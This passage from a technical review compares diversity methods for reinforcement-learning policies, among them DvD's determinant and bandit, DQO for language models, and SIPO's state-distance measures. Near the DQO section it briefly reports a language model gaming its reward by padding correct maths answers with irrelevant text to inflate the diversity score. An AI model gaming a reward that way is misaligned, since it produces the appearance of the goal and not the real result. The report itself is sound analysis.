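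The same explanation applies to RSPO's filter, which also measures difference by action probabilities. The filter could accept a policy that only swaps the order of attacking and moving, even though a person watching the recording would see no real change. A later method, SIPO, from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), instead compares the states that policies reach.

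## Diversity via determinants: adapting the weight on difference during training

The score that rated look-alike StarCraft policies at 0.981 comes from an earlier method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD). Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to improve exploration. They train several policies at once, called a population, hoping that a varied group will find solutions a single policy would miss. DvD measures the difference within the whole population with one number and changes the bonus weight w during training.

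### One score for the whole population

To describe a policy, DvD samples a set of states and lists the action the policy would take in each. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose features, as DOMiNO requires. A kernel, a function that turns distance into similarity, then compares two lists x_i and x_j:

$$k_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical lists and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length scale σ sets how quickly it falls. DvD puts the similarities of all pairs into a matrix K and uses its determinant as the diversity score.

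For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19, 0.5 gives 0.75, and 0.1 gives 0.99. For three policies it is

$$\det K = 1-k_{12}^2-k_{13}^2-k_{23}^2+2\,k_{12}k_{13}k_{23}$$

If policies 1 and 2 are identical, then k₁₂ = 1 and k₁₃ = k₂₃, so the determinant is 0 no matter how far away the third policy is. The same happens in a population of any size, because a matrix with two identical rows has a determinant of 0.

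DOMiNO's score doesn't penalize duplicates in this way, so in the earlier example policies at 0, 0 and 4 outscored an even spread at 0, 2 and 4. With σ = 1, the determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.96 for the second.

The determinant barely grows once the policies are far apart. Two policies at a distance of 2σ already have a determinant of 0.98, so moving them farther apart can add only 0.02. The choice of σ therefore determines how far apart policies must be to count as different, and if σ is too small, almost any two policies count as completely different.

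For nearly identical policies, the determinant depends on the directions in which they differ. For two such policies, it behaves like the average pairwise distance, as Parker-Holder and colleagues state. They say the same of three, but in that case the leading terms cancel. With σ = 1, the determinant is then about four times the squared area of the triangle that the three lists form. Three policies that differ only along a single line therefore have a determinant near zero, even if their pairwise distances are as large as those of three policies that differ in two directions.

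### Why not use the average distance?

Parker-Holder and colleagues compare the determinant with average pairwise distance, the usual measure in novelty search. If a population splits into two tight clusters, moving them apart can make the average distance as large as we like, but the determinant stays close to 0 because the population still contains only two kinds of behavior.

They illustrate the problem with a small decision task in which each policy is a pair of moves, and each move is −1 (left), 0 (down) or 1 (right). Five policies are optimal: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). If all five agents in a population earn the reward, the population's determinant is above 0 only if each agent follows a different one of these policies.

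A different population has a higher average distance than the five optimal policies. The version printed in the paper has only four members and a lower average distance than the optimal five, but adding (1, −1) makes the argument work. The population then contains the four corners, with (1, 1) twice, and leaves out (0, 0).

| Population | Average pairwise distance | Determinant (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
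| All five optimal policies | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| Four corners, one of them twice | 2.05 | 0 |

The policy in the middle lowers the average distance because it is fairly close to all the others. An algorithm that maximizes that average would replace it with a copy of a corner policy.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also claim that the determinant is low when all the descriptions lie in a plane, but this depends on the kernel. A linear kernel multiplies two policies' descriptions entry by entry and adds up the results. With this kernel, any three or more policies described by two numbers have a determinant of exactly 0, including the five optimal ones here. With the exponential kernel above, distinct policies always have a determinant above 0.

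### Theorem 3.3

DvD maximizes the sum of the returns of its n policies plus the weighted determinant:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}v(\pi_i)+w\,\det K$$

Theorem 3.3 in the paper applies to a task with finitely many states and actions and at least n distinct optimal policies, where every other policy falls short of the optimal return v* by more than some gap Δ. For such a task, there is a weight w above 0 for which only populations of n distinct optimal policies maximize the objective.

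The proof relies on the determinant being at most 1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of K, which are never negative and add up to n, so their product is largest when they all equal 1. A population with at least one suboptimal policy therefore totals less than n·v* − Δ + w. A population of optimal policies totals at least n·v*, so it scores higher if w is below Δ. Among optimal populations, a duplicate policy reduces the bonus to 0.

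The theorem doesn't cover policies that are only nearly optimal. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the only real alternative earns 99, and their similarity is 0.1. Two copies of the best policy total 200, while the best policy and the alternative total 199 + 0.99w, where w is the weight on diversity. The two copies score higher for any w below about 1.01, so the weights that the proof allows are too small for the objective to favor including the alternative.

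A larger w would add diversity, and the limit on the determinant also limits how much return is lost. Since n copies of the best policy have a total return of n·v*, a population that maximizes the objective can fall short of that total by at most w. So w acts like a slack shared by the whole population, but only at the exact maximum, which training may never reach. The weight also has to suit the scale of the rewards. A bonus of at most 0.5 would have little effect beside returns in the thousands unless the training code rescales them.

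The theorem has two other limitations. The gap Δ disappears if policies can act randomly, for the same reason as in the corresponding proof for reward switching. The theorem's policy descriptions also list the action in every state, so two optimal policies count as distinct even if they differ only in a state that neither visits.

### How the bandit sets the weight

Parker-Holder and colleagues don't require any minimum return. Instead, they switch the diversity bonus on and off by choosing between w = 0 and w = 0.5 throughout training. They treat this choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying them with using the best one so far. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

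1. For each weight, keep a probability distribution over its success rate. At the start, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. Draw one rate at random from each distribution and use the weight with the higher draw.
3. Update the policies with that weight and check whether the return has gone up since the last round.
4. Count a rise as a success for that weight and anything else as a failure, and update its distribution.

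Suppose that w = 0.5 has succeeded in 3 of 10 rounds and w = 0 in 6 of 10. The algorithm then selects w = 0.5 in about one draw out of ten, so it keeps testing the bonus. If the bonus starts to help, its success rate rises and the algorithm uses it more.

This makes training less likely to keep rewarding difference when difference lowers the return. But the rule depends only on whether the return last rose or fell. A population whose return has fallen from 1,000 to 500 counts as a success if it then climbs to 501. DOMiNO's multiplier, in contrast, keeps shifting weight to the task reward until the policy's return is back above its floor.

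The rule also protects only the best member's performance. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Piao et al., 2024) describes the success signal as an improvement in the best member, so the other members can do poorly without affecting the weight. If the bonus rarely helps, the algorithm sets w to 0 most of the time, and nothing then stops the policies from converging.

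The rule can also record failures for a bonus that makes a later gain possible, because a detour may lower the return for many rounds before raising it. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes a simplification by assuming each weight has a fixed success rate, although the usefulness of exploration changes during training. After hundreds of rounds, the old counts are so large that the rule adapts slowly.

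### Deceptive rewards and tasks with two solutions

The first version of DvD, DvD-ES, uses evolution strategies (ES), which randomly alter a policy's parameters many times, test each altered copy, and move the parameters toward the copies that did well. DvD-ES evaluates the return of each altered copy separately, but it computes the determinant for groups containing one altered copy of every policy. It then updates all the policies at once.

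This joint update addresses a problem with novelty search: policies may take turns abandoning a behavior and returning to it. Parker-Holder and colleagues compared DvD-ES with plain ES and with NSR-ES, a novelty-search method that updates one policy at a time using average pairwise distance. For both DvD-ES and NSR-ES, they described each policy by its actions in 20 randomly chosen states.

In the first test, a point had to reach a goal behind a wall, and its reward was minus its distance from the goal. Heading straight for the goal ends at the wall, with a return of about −800. Going around the wall is worse at first but eventually gives more than −600. DvD-ES, with five policies per run, got around the wall in all ten runs, while the other two methods got stuck. However, Zhou and colleagues later found that plain PPO learned to go around the wall without any bonus. So the test shows that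 DvD helps evolution strategies, but the wall isn't much of an obstacle for reinforcement learning in general.

The next tasks were designed to have two solutions. Parker-Holder and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant for running either forward or backward, then tested each population in both directions. With three policies and ten seeds per task, DvD-ES learned both directions on both bodies. Plain ES quickly learned to run the cheetah backward but did poorly at running it forward, and it learned nothing with the ant.

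This is direct evidence of two different solutions, since it doesn't rely on a diversity score or on watching videos. But running forward and running backward are about as different as two behaviors can be, and the designers knew in advance that there were two solutions. Performance got worse when they trained five policies on the cheetah instead of three. They suggest adapting the population size as well as the weight on diversity.

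The experiments also included four standard movement tasks where variety matters less, with five policies and five seeds. NSR-ES failed to train on any of them. DvD-ES lost little return compared with plain ES, and it did better on a two-legged walker. The walker earns a bonus for staying upright, which creates a local optimum at a return of about 1,000.

Several checks varied the design:

- Keeping w at 0.5 throughout gave lower returns than the bandit in all five environments tested, though it still did well compared with NSR-ES.
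- Changing the number of sampled states, or the way of choosing them, made little difference on the point task and a simulated swimmer.
- Five of six kernels gave similar results on the swimmer, with median returns of 349 to 363. The sixth, the rational quadratic kernel, reached only 247, but it had the highest return on the walker, 2,113 against 1,867 to 1,982.

The fixed-weight result supports the bandit, but it doesn't show that the population stayed both good and varied. The graphs show only the best policy's return for the movement tasks, and only the best policy in each direction for the two-direction tasks.

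### Teaching a simulated human to run

The second version builds on TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, so it can use data collected by any member of the population. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested it on Humanoid, a simulated human body that earns 5 points for every step it stays upright. Standing still for the whole episode gives about 5,000 points, which is why many training runs get stuck at that score.

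DvD-TD3 trained five policies that shared one network for estimating future reward. Each method had one million steps in total, including 25,000 random steps at the start, and was run with seven seeds. The median return of the best policy was 6,091 for DvD-TD3, 5,654 for five policies without the diversity bonus and 5,727 for a single policy. DvD-TD3's improvements over both alternatives are narrowly significant at the 5 percent level.

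The comparison with five policies and no bonus matters most because it shows that having several policies didn't help by itself. The gain from the bonus was about 8 percent. Parker-Holder and colleagues add that earlier work with soft actor-critic needed three million steps to reach 6,000. However, DvD took more computing time on average, and the results don't include a measure of how much the five policies differed.

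### What the determinant measured in a later comparison

Zhou and colleagues used the determinant to score the diversity of policies from their method, RSPO, and from five other methods on four simulated bodies. Because their policies are stochastic, they compared action probabilities instead of single actions. They trained five policies with each method and averaged the scores over three seeds.

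| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain restarts | 0.033 | 0.418 | 0.188 | 0.965 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 0.051 | 0.468 | 0.179 | 0.996 |
| Trained together with a cross-entropy bonus | 0.160 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.999 |
| DvD | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.542 | 1.000 |
| SMERL | 0.003 | 0.674 | 0.669 | not reported |
| RSPO | 0.359 | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.999 |

On Humanoid, the methods' diversity scores are nearly the same. Plain restarts, which do nothing to encourage diversity, reached 0.965, and all the specialized methods with a reported score reached at least 0.996. Zhou and colleagues left out SMERL's score because its return was much lower than the others'. To compare settings of RSPO on Humanoid, they made the kernel's denominator ten times larger, and the scores of the first two policies then ranged from 0.604 to 0.748.

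If the kernel in DvD-TD3 saturated like the one in this table, the diversity bonus could hardly have increased during training on Humanoid, and it would be harder to attribute the improvement in return to greater diversity.

Scores on HalfCheetah range more widely, from 0.003 for SMERL to 0.359 for RSPO, but the ratio between these scores exaggerates the difference. If all five policies were equally similar to each other, a score of 0.003 would correspond to a pairwise similarity of 0.84, and a score of 0.359 to a similarity of 0.39. Some scores also varied a great deal between seeds, such as DvD's on Hopper, which averaged 0.656 with a standard deviation of 0.523.

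Zhou and colleagues add that policies from the other methods often behaved very similarly despite diversity scores above zero. In StarCraft, too, only three of the four DvD policies on the hard map looked different, yet the set had the maximum score of 1.000. Someone who reads only the scores would therefore think the policies differ more than they do.

### Separating reward from difference

Jiang and colleagues replaced the bandit with an archive, a store of the best policies found so far. Their method, Phasic Diversity Optimization, has two phases. In the first, each policy trains on reward alone. In the second, the algorithm copies good policies from the archive, trains the copies to increase the determinant, and evaluates them. A copy enters the archive only if it beats a stored policy or fills an empty place, so a failed attempt at diversity can't overwrite a good policy.

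They had to change the determinant because their algorithm periodically replaces the worst policy with a copy of a stored one. Any exact copy makes the determinant 0, which breaks the usual calculation of its gradient. They therefore use

$$\tilde K=\beta K+(1-\beta)I$$

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.9, two identical policies score 0.19 instead of 0. This makes the calculation possible but doesn't separate exact copies by itself, because the slope of an exponential kernel is zero at a distance of zero. Something else, such as random variation in training, has to move them apart first.

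They compared the methods on a simulated dogfight, in which a plane earns points for locking onto an opponent and loses points when the opponent locks onto it. They used five seeds, with five policies per run, and divided the archive into 100 cells by the plane's average use of two controls. The results are below.

| Method | Best return | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Population training without a diversity bonus | 968 | 20.2 |
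| DvD | 575 | 33.0 |
| DvD variant with a different bandit | 634 | 40.0 |
| Phasic Diversity Optimization | 972 | 50.8 |

DvD filled more cells than training without a bonus, but its best return was about 40 percent lower, so the bandit did not protect the return here. Jiang and colleagues write that the bandit may fail because success rates keep shifting during training, and because a period with an unsuitable weight can do lasting damage even if the bandit later stops selecting it. However, they designed the task themselves and used DvD's original pair of weights without tuning it.

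The archive protects only its best policies. In many of the filled cells, the planes had not learned to attack, and more training on diversity in the second phase lowered the worst return in the archive. Someone who needs every policy to be usable would still have to set a minimum return.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) also uses determinants, but it describes a diversity measure for competitive games that rises slightly when a duplicate policy is added, whereas the determinant would drop to 0. The measure is based on determinantal point processes, which are probability models that draw a set of items with a probability proportional to its determinant. It is the average number of items drawn, which is about 1.17 for two identical policies and a third that is completely different, compared with 1.5 for three completely different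 policies.

### Determinants for language models

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, apply the determinant to a language model's answers. Their method, DQO, samples several answers to the same prompt. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the determinant of the similarity matrix L measures how varied the answers are. DQO uses a fixed w, with no bandit or minimum quality.

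Each answer earns its quality reward plus a bonus for what it adds to the group:

$$w\,\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

Here L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i. Adding I keeps the logarithm from becoming a huge negative number when two answers are nearly identical, but it also weakens the penalty for repetition. With two answers and w = 1, each earns 0.41 if they are identical and 0.69 if they are unrelated. Adding 0.1 times I instead gives −1.66 and 0.10, a gap about six times as large.

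In their experiments on a set of general instructions, reducing the multiple of I from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct words from 0.28 to 0.57 but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. This multiple therefore controls how much quality the model loses, even though it looks like a numerical detail.

They also tested the argument against average distance by asking a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit:

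- Trained on reward alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times.
- With average pairwise distance as the bonus, it recommended four cities, and New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers.
- With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, although Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans still made up 86.

The determinant produced more variety than average distance, but most of the extra cities appeared only once.

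On the general instructions, Chen and colleagues report an average quality of 5.92, compared with 5.65 for a model trained on reward alone. But they also report 6.56 for what appears to be the same setting in another comparison, so the gain of 0.27 is smaller than the discrepancy between their own figures. On school mathematics problems, the chance that a single answer was right hardly changed (76.3 percent against 76.8), while the chance that at least one of ten was right rose from 87.9 to 91.2 percent.

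The mathematics task also produced a clear case of degenerate diversity. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised the determinant without lowering the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced this reward with a learned model that scores the whole response.

*Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses determinants, to train video generators. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses them without further training, to select a varied set from a pool of answers that the model has already produced. On a benchmark of questions with several valid interpretations, the pools contained at most 42 percent of those interpretations on average, and the selected sets kept only about half of the interpretations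 in the pools. The determinant can't add an interpretation that the model never sampled, and which answers count as different depends on the embedding network.

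## SIPO: why common measures miss visible differences between strategies

A determinant combines pairwise similarities into one score, so its usefulness depends on how well each pair is compared. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues argue that many common measures can rate two look-alike policies as very different, or fail to separate a small difference from a large one. Their method, SIPO (State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization), instead measures the distance between the states that two policies visit. Two of the researchers, Wei Fu and Yi Wu, had also worked on RSPO, whose action-based measure is among those the paper criticizes.

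### Five routes across a grid

The main example in the SIPO paper is a 5 × 5 grid. An agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right by moving right or down. Every route takes eight moves, so all the policies are optimal. Two of them zigzag down the diagonal as mirror images, and a third follows the upper edge and then the right side. Most people would call the two zigzags similar and the edge route different.

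| Measure | Two zigzags | Zigzag and edge route |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | small difference | large difference |
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between trajectories | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share of decisions on which the policies disagree | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between visited cells | 5.7 | 11.3 |

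The KL divergence becomes infinite when one policy takes an action that the other never takes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded variant, reaches its maximum of log 2 for any two policies that each follow a single, different path. Neither measure can therefore distinguish one such pair of policies from another.

Counting disagreements wrongly rates the two zigzags as more different from each other than the zigzag is from the edge route. The zigzags meet at the start and at three more cells on the diagonal, and they choose opposite moves at each, which makes 8 disagreements in 16 decisions. The zigzag and the edge route disagree at the start and then pass through different cells, so they disagree in only 2 of 16 decisions if we assume that each policy would copy the other's moves in cells it never visits. That assumption is arbitrary, because training doesn't determine what a policy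 does in those cells.

The last two rows match human judgment. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least total distance needed to move one set of visited cells onto the other. For the zigzags, four cells each move one diagonal step of length 1.41, for a total of 5.7. The edge route needs eight such steps.

Measures of state occupancy fail in a different way, as the third, fourth and fifth policies show. The third and fourth both stay in the upper part of the grid, while the fifth goes elsewhere. But the third shares no cells with either of the others along the way. A measure that only compares how often two policies visit each cell does not account for which cells are close together, so it scores the third policy as equally different from the fourth and the fifth.

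This is consistent with *AutoQD* (2025), which describes the occupancy measure as a complete characterization of a policy's behavior. In a fully observable task, under standard assumptions, each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy. But judging whether two occupancy measures are similar still requires a distance between states.

Fu and colleagues overstate the point when they apply it to Masood and Doshi-Velez's maximum mean discrepancy. That measure averages a similarity between states that decreases with distance, so it depends on how far apart two states are unless the similarity drops so quickly that all distinct states count as unrelated. One version of SIPO uses the same kind of similarity.

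### The idle footballer

A more realistic example comes from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. One player dribbles toward the goal while a teammate stands in the backfield, far from the play. If the teammate stays there but its actions change at random, an action-based measure can give a high diversity score even though the team's strategy is the same. The game also has duplicate actions, which are different commands with the same effect.

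Measuring the distance between states closes this loophole only for actions that don't move the player. If the distance includes players' positions, two policies would still be far apart when an idle player wanders left in one and right in the other, even though the attack is the same.

### One policy at a time or all together

RSPO trains policies one after another, but we could also train all of them together and require every pair to differ by at least δ. With ten policies, joint training has to satisfy 45 constraints at once, while sequential training has at most nine at a time.

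When policies are trained one at a time, an early choice can block better combinations. Suppose policies lie on a line and only three earn anything. The policy at 0 earns 10, and those at −1 and 1 earn 9 each. We want two policies at least 2 apart. Joint training would choose −1 and 1, for a total of 18. Sequential training chooses 0 first, after which no policy far enough away earns anything, so its total is 10.

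If we halve the threshold to 1, sequential training takes 0 and then 1, for a total of 19. More generally, Theorem 4.1 in the paper shows that for any measure that is a true distance, choosing policies one at a time with threshold δ/2 gives a total return at least as high as the best joint solution with threshold δ.

Each chosen policy excludes every policy less than δ/2 away from it. Policies in the joint solution are at least δ apart, so one chosen policy can't exclude two of them. After k − 1 choices, at least one of the best k policies in the joint solution is therefore still available, and the k-th choice earns at least as much as the k-th best policy in the joint solution. Summing these comparisons over k proves the theorem.

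The result needs two assumptions that are hard to satisfy in practice. Every round must find the best policy that meets the constraint, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. The measure must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. RSPO's cross-entropy isn't a distance, and squared distances, which DOMiNO uses, violate the inequality too. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. For squared distances, the threshold would have to fall to a quarter instead of a half.

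Fu and colleagues also tested the two approaches in a flat world where an agent earns 1 for touching any landmark. They trained as many policies as there were landmarks, with six seeds. With four landmarks, joint training reached 2.0 on average and sequential training 3.5. With five, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. They explain that joint training converged only when the agents explored very little, whereas sequential training tolerated more random movement and could run for longer. However, sequential training can take longer overall because its rounds can't run in parallel.

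### The multiplier is on the difference

SIPO trains policies one at a time. For each reference policy π_j it keeps a Lagrange multiplier μ_j, and it looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{0\le\mu_j\le\mu_{\max}}\ v(\pi)+\sum_j \mu_j\bigl(D(\pi,\pi_j)-\delta\bigr)$$

DOMiNO's multiplier protects the return, while SIPO's protects the difference, and SIPO has no floor on return. Training a new policy works as follows:

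1. Set every μ_j to 0, so that the policy starts by pursuing the task reward alone.
2. Collect trajectories and add the bonus w · Σ μ_j b_j(s) to the task reward at each step. Each b_j measures how far the state is from those π_j visited.
3. Raise μ_j in proportion to the shortfall if the distance from π_j is below δ, and lower it if the distance is above δ. Keep it between 0 and 10.
4. Update the policy with PPO and repeat from step 2.
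5. When training ends, store a large batch of the policy's trajectories, so that it can serve as a reference policy.

Every trajectory contributes its task reward, whereas the filter of Zhou and colleagues withholds it from trajectories that resemble earlier policies.

There are two versions of the bonus. SIPO-RBF uses the same exponential kernel as DvD, applied to states instead of actions:

$$b_j(s)=-\frac{1}{H}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{s'\sim\pi_j}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

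Here H is the episode length and s′ runs over the stored states of π_j. The bonus penalizes closeness to those states. Its sum over an episode lies between −1 and 0, so it isn't a true distance, and Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover it. The thresholds listed for this version are positive, so the code presumably shifts or rescales the value.

SIPO-WD uses the Wasserstein distance. A network f_j learns to give high values to states the new policy visits and low values to states π_j visited:

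$$b_j(s)=\frac{1}{H}\Bigl(f_j(s)-\operatorname*{avg}_{s'\sim\pi_j} f_j(s')\Bigr)$$

This resembles SMERL's discriminator, but with a limit on how steeply f_j can change between nearby states. For the robot that signals its code by lifting its arm 9 or 10 centimeters, the values of f_j at the two states can therefore differ by at most the one-centimeter distance between them. The implementation enforces this limit only roughly, by keeping every network weight between −0.01 and 0.01.

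Fu and colleagues prove that training converges to a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, provided that return and distance vary smoothly with the policy. This is weaker than the exact optimum that Theorem 4.1 requires, and the cap on the multipliers weakens it further. If returns lie between 0 and R, the proof allows a policy to miss the distance threshold δ by up to R/(w·μ_max), because only a larger shortfall would bring a penalty greater than R. Fu and colleagues advise choosing w so that R = w·μ_max·δ, which makes the permitted shortfall equal to δ. The proof then guarantees only a distance of at least zero, so evidence that SIPO keeps policies apart has to come from experiments.

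### How much reward SIPO gives up

Fu and colleagues used three sets of tasks: movement of a simulated human body, the two StarCraft battles on which Zhou and colleagues had tested RSPO, and three football scenarios. They reimplemented the competing methods and gave every method the same amount of training, with five seeds for the body and StarCraft tasks and three for football. The main comparisons use four policies, and the table gives their average return or winning rate, followed by the diversity score.

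| Method | Humanoid: return / diversity | Counterattack: wins / routes | Corner kick: wins / routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO-RBF | 3,508 / 0.53 | 70% / 3.3 | 72% / 2.7 |
| SIPO-WD | 3,763 / 0.71 | 41% / 3.0 | 56% / 3.0 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 5,191 / 0.12 | 46% / 2.3 | 75% / 1.7 |
| RSPO | 1,455 / 0.53 | 76% / 2.0 | 23% / 1.6 |
| SMERL | 4,253 / 0.01 | 45% / 1.3 | 67% / 1.0 |
| DvD | 4,498 / 0.40 | out of memory | out of memory |
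| Plain PPO | 5,299 / not reported | 50% / 1.7 | 71% / 2.0 |

On the humanoid, SIPO's policies did not stay close to the best return, averaging 66 percent (RBF) and 71 percent (WD) of plain PPO's. With α = 0.9, the minimum return would be 4,769, and only the first SIPO-RBF policy, at 4,864, would meet it. The fourth SIPO-RBF policy scored 2,333. The search for difference does not explain all of the loss, since the first SIPO-WD policy scored only 3,909 although it had no reference policy to differ from. The fourth SIPO-WD policy scored nearly as much, at 3,589. DvD may be the better choice on this task, with 85 percent of PPO's return and a diversity score of 0.40, though that diversity score varied a great deal between seeds.

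The humanoid diversity score is the distance between the policies' joint torques. None of the bonuses had direct access to the torques, so this is a fairer test than scoring each method by its own measure. Fu and colleagues also reimplemented DOMiNO and got a diversity of only 0.01. They had little success in improving this result and left DOMiNO out of the main comparison.

In StarCraft, learning extra strategies barely reduced performance, and SIPO-RBF won 99 to 100 percent of its battles. Fu and colleagues measured diversity here with an estimate of state entropy, which is high when the pooled states of all four policies are widely spread. On the easy map, both versions of SIPO scored higher (0.038 and 0.036) than the best rival (0.032). On the hard map, SIPO-RBF led with 0.072, but SIPO-WD's 0.056 was no better than DvD's 0.057. This measure favors SIPO because SIPO's bonus rewards something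 close to spreading states apart.

In football, SIPO-RBF won at least as often as plain PPO in all three scenarios and found more ways to score. SIPO-WD won less often, and its results varied widely. For example, its second counterattack policy won an average of 44 percent of the time over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

### The state-based score that also failed

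Fu and colleagues first used state entropy to measure diversity in football too. In one comparison, SIPO-RBF found four different ways of passing the ball, while four plain PPO runs all kept passing to the same player. The PPO runs still had higher state entropy, 0.0397 against 0.0378, because the players shot from different positions, which affected the measure more than an extra pass did.

The SIPO paper replaces the score with a count of different passing routes. For each winning attack, it lists the player nearest the ball at every step, drops the steps when the ball is between players, and merges repeats. Two policies count as the same only if they produce the same sequence of players. This is a sensible definition of a strategy in football, but the paper adopted it after the original score did not match the recordings, and each new game would need its own rule.

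With four policies, there is little room to improve the count. In the easiest scenario, in which three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper, plain PPO found 2.7 routes and both versions of SIPO found 3.0. With ten policies, SIPO-WD found 5.7, SIPO-RBF 4.3, Masood and Doshi-Velez's method 3.7 and RSPO 2.3. With every seed, SIPO also found the one-two, in which a player passes to a teammate and immediately gets the ball back behind the defender. None of the other methods found it.

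Changing one part of SIPO-WD at a time gives a better idea of what made the difference:

| Version | Three against one | Counterattack | Corner kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SIPO-WD | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy in place of state distance | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Filter in place of multipliers | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed multiplier of 0.2 | 1.0 | did not converge | did not converge |
| All policies trained together | 2.7 | out of memory | out of memory |

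The adaptive multiplier mattered more than the state distance. Removing the state distance made little difference in the small scenario and more in the corner kick, where all eleven players act and there are more idle players to exploit. A separate test supports this explanation. Adding the players' actions to SIPO-RBF's state description left the count at 3.0 in the small scenario but lowered it from 2.7 to 1.0 in the corner kick. The results for joint training show mainly that it needs more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory in the larger scenarios. The one direct comparison, 2.7 against 3.0 over three seeds, is too close to show which method is better.

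### Which state variables count

SIPO needs a list of state variables, which the designer chose for each task. For the humanoid, the list was everything the policy observes except the torques. In StarCraft, it covered the positions, health and other properties of the player's own units, and in football, the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. The distance excluded enemies in both games, so two strategies that move the enemies differently but leave the player's side in similar positions would count as alike.

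Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the state contains many irrelevant features, because the policies may differ only in those features. SIPO-WD still found 3.0 routes when they added random numbers to the state and when they used the full 115-number observation. But plain PPO already finds 2.7 routes in that scenario, so a failure would have been hard to notice. A test that replaced the list of numbers with camera images of the humanoid was more encouraging. The diversity score was 0.62, below the 0.71 for the list but above RSPO's 0.53.

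Units also matter, because a variable with larger numbers counts for more. The choice of threshold, δ, matters too. Fu and colleagues set it by training two policies without any constraint, measuring the distance between them, and multiplying that distance by 1.2 or 1.4. Their thresholds for SIPO-WD ranged from 0.004 in one football scenario to 0.2 on the hard StarCraft map, so a value of δ has no meaning outside its own task. If the two initial policies happen to differ a lot, every later policy must also meet a higher threshold.

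Research on learning skills without a task has run into the same problem. Several methods, such as METRA (described in *Can a MISL Fly?*, 2024), have replaced mutual information, the quantity behind SMERL, with a Wasserstein measure, which requires a distance between states. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) lists distances including straight-line distance, a measure based on how rarely the agent visits a state, the separation of states in time, and the distance between written descriptions of the states.

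*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) repeats the criticism that straight-line distance favors easy changes, such as waving a robot's arm instead of moving the object in front of it. Braun and colleagues avoid this by choosing the variables for each task by hand, which works because they know in advance what a different solution would look like. For pushing a cube, they compare the cube's paths. For pressing a button, they compare the robot's poses and the contact forces between the button and each part of the robot.

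How a designer combines the distances between policies also matters. Parker-Holder and colleagues object to using the average distance. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) also rejects the average, because a single outlier can supply all the diversity, and proposes the smallest pairwise distance instead. SIPO's separate constraint for every pair has the same effect as using the smallest distance.

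### Why action-based measures are still in use

Recent papers still use action-based measures. *Graph-SND* (2026) works with System Neural Diversity, the average difference between the action distributions of agents in a team. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ten training seeds by how much their action distributions diverge. It uses only states that the trained policies reach, which excludes arbitrary differences in unvisited states, but an idle footballer's random commands would still count.

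Comparing actions can also be useful. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that action distributions reflect what an agent intends to do, even when chance changes the outcome. Two policies that make different decisions in a noisy game might visit similar states on average, so a measure based on states could miss the difference. The choice of measure depends on whether the user cares about decisions or their results, and for a backup route around an obstacle, the result matters more.

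Other recent work tests measures against a separate description of behavior. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) studies tasks with several rewards and checks whether policies with similar returns also behave alike. It offers scores for how well returns and behavior agree, and warns that comparing policies only by their returns may mislead when agreement is poor. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) runs a comparable check on language models that solve mathematics problems. It groups correct solutions by approach and counts the groups a model's answers cover. Training that rewards varied wording and equations preserved the scores for both kinds of variety, but the variety came mostly from different versions of the same approach.

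## Cooperative games: partners that look different because they sabotage each other

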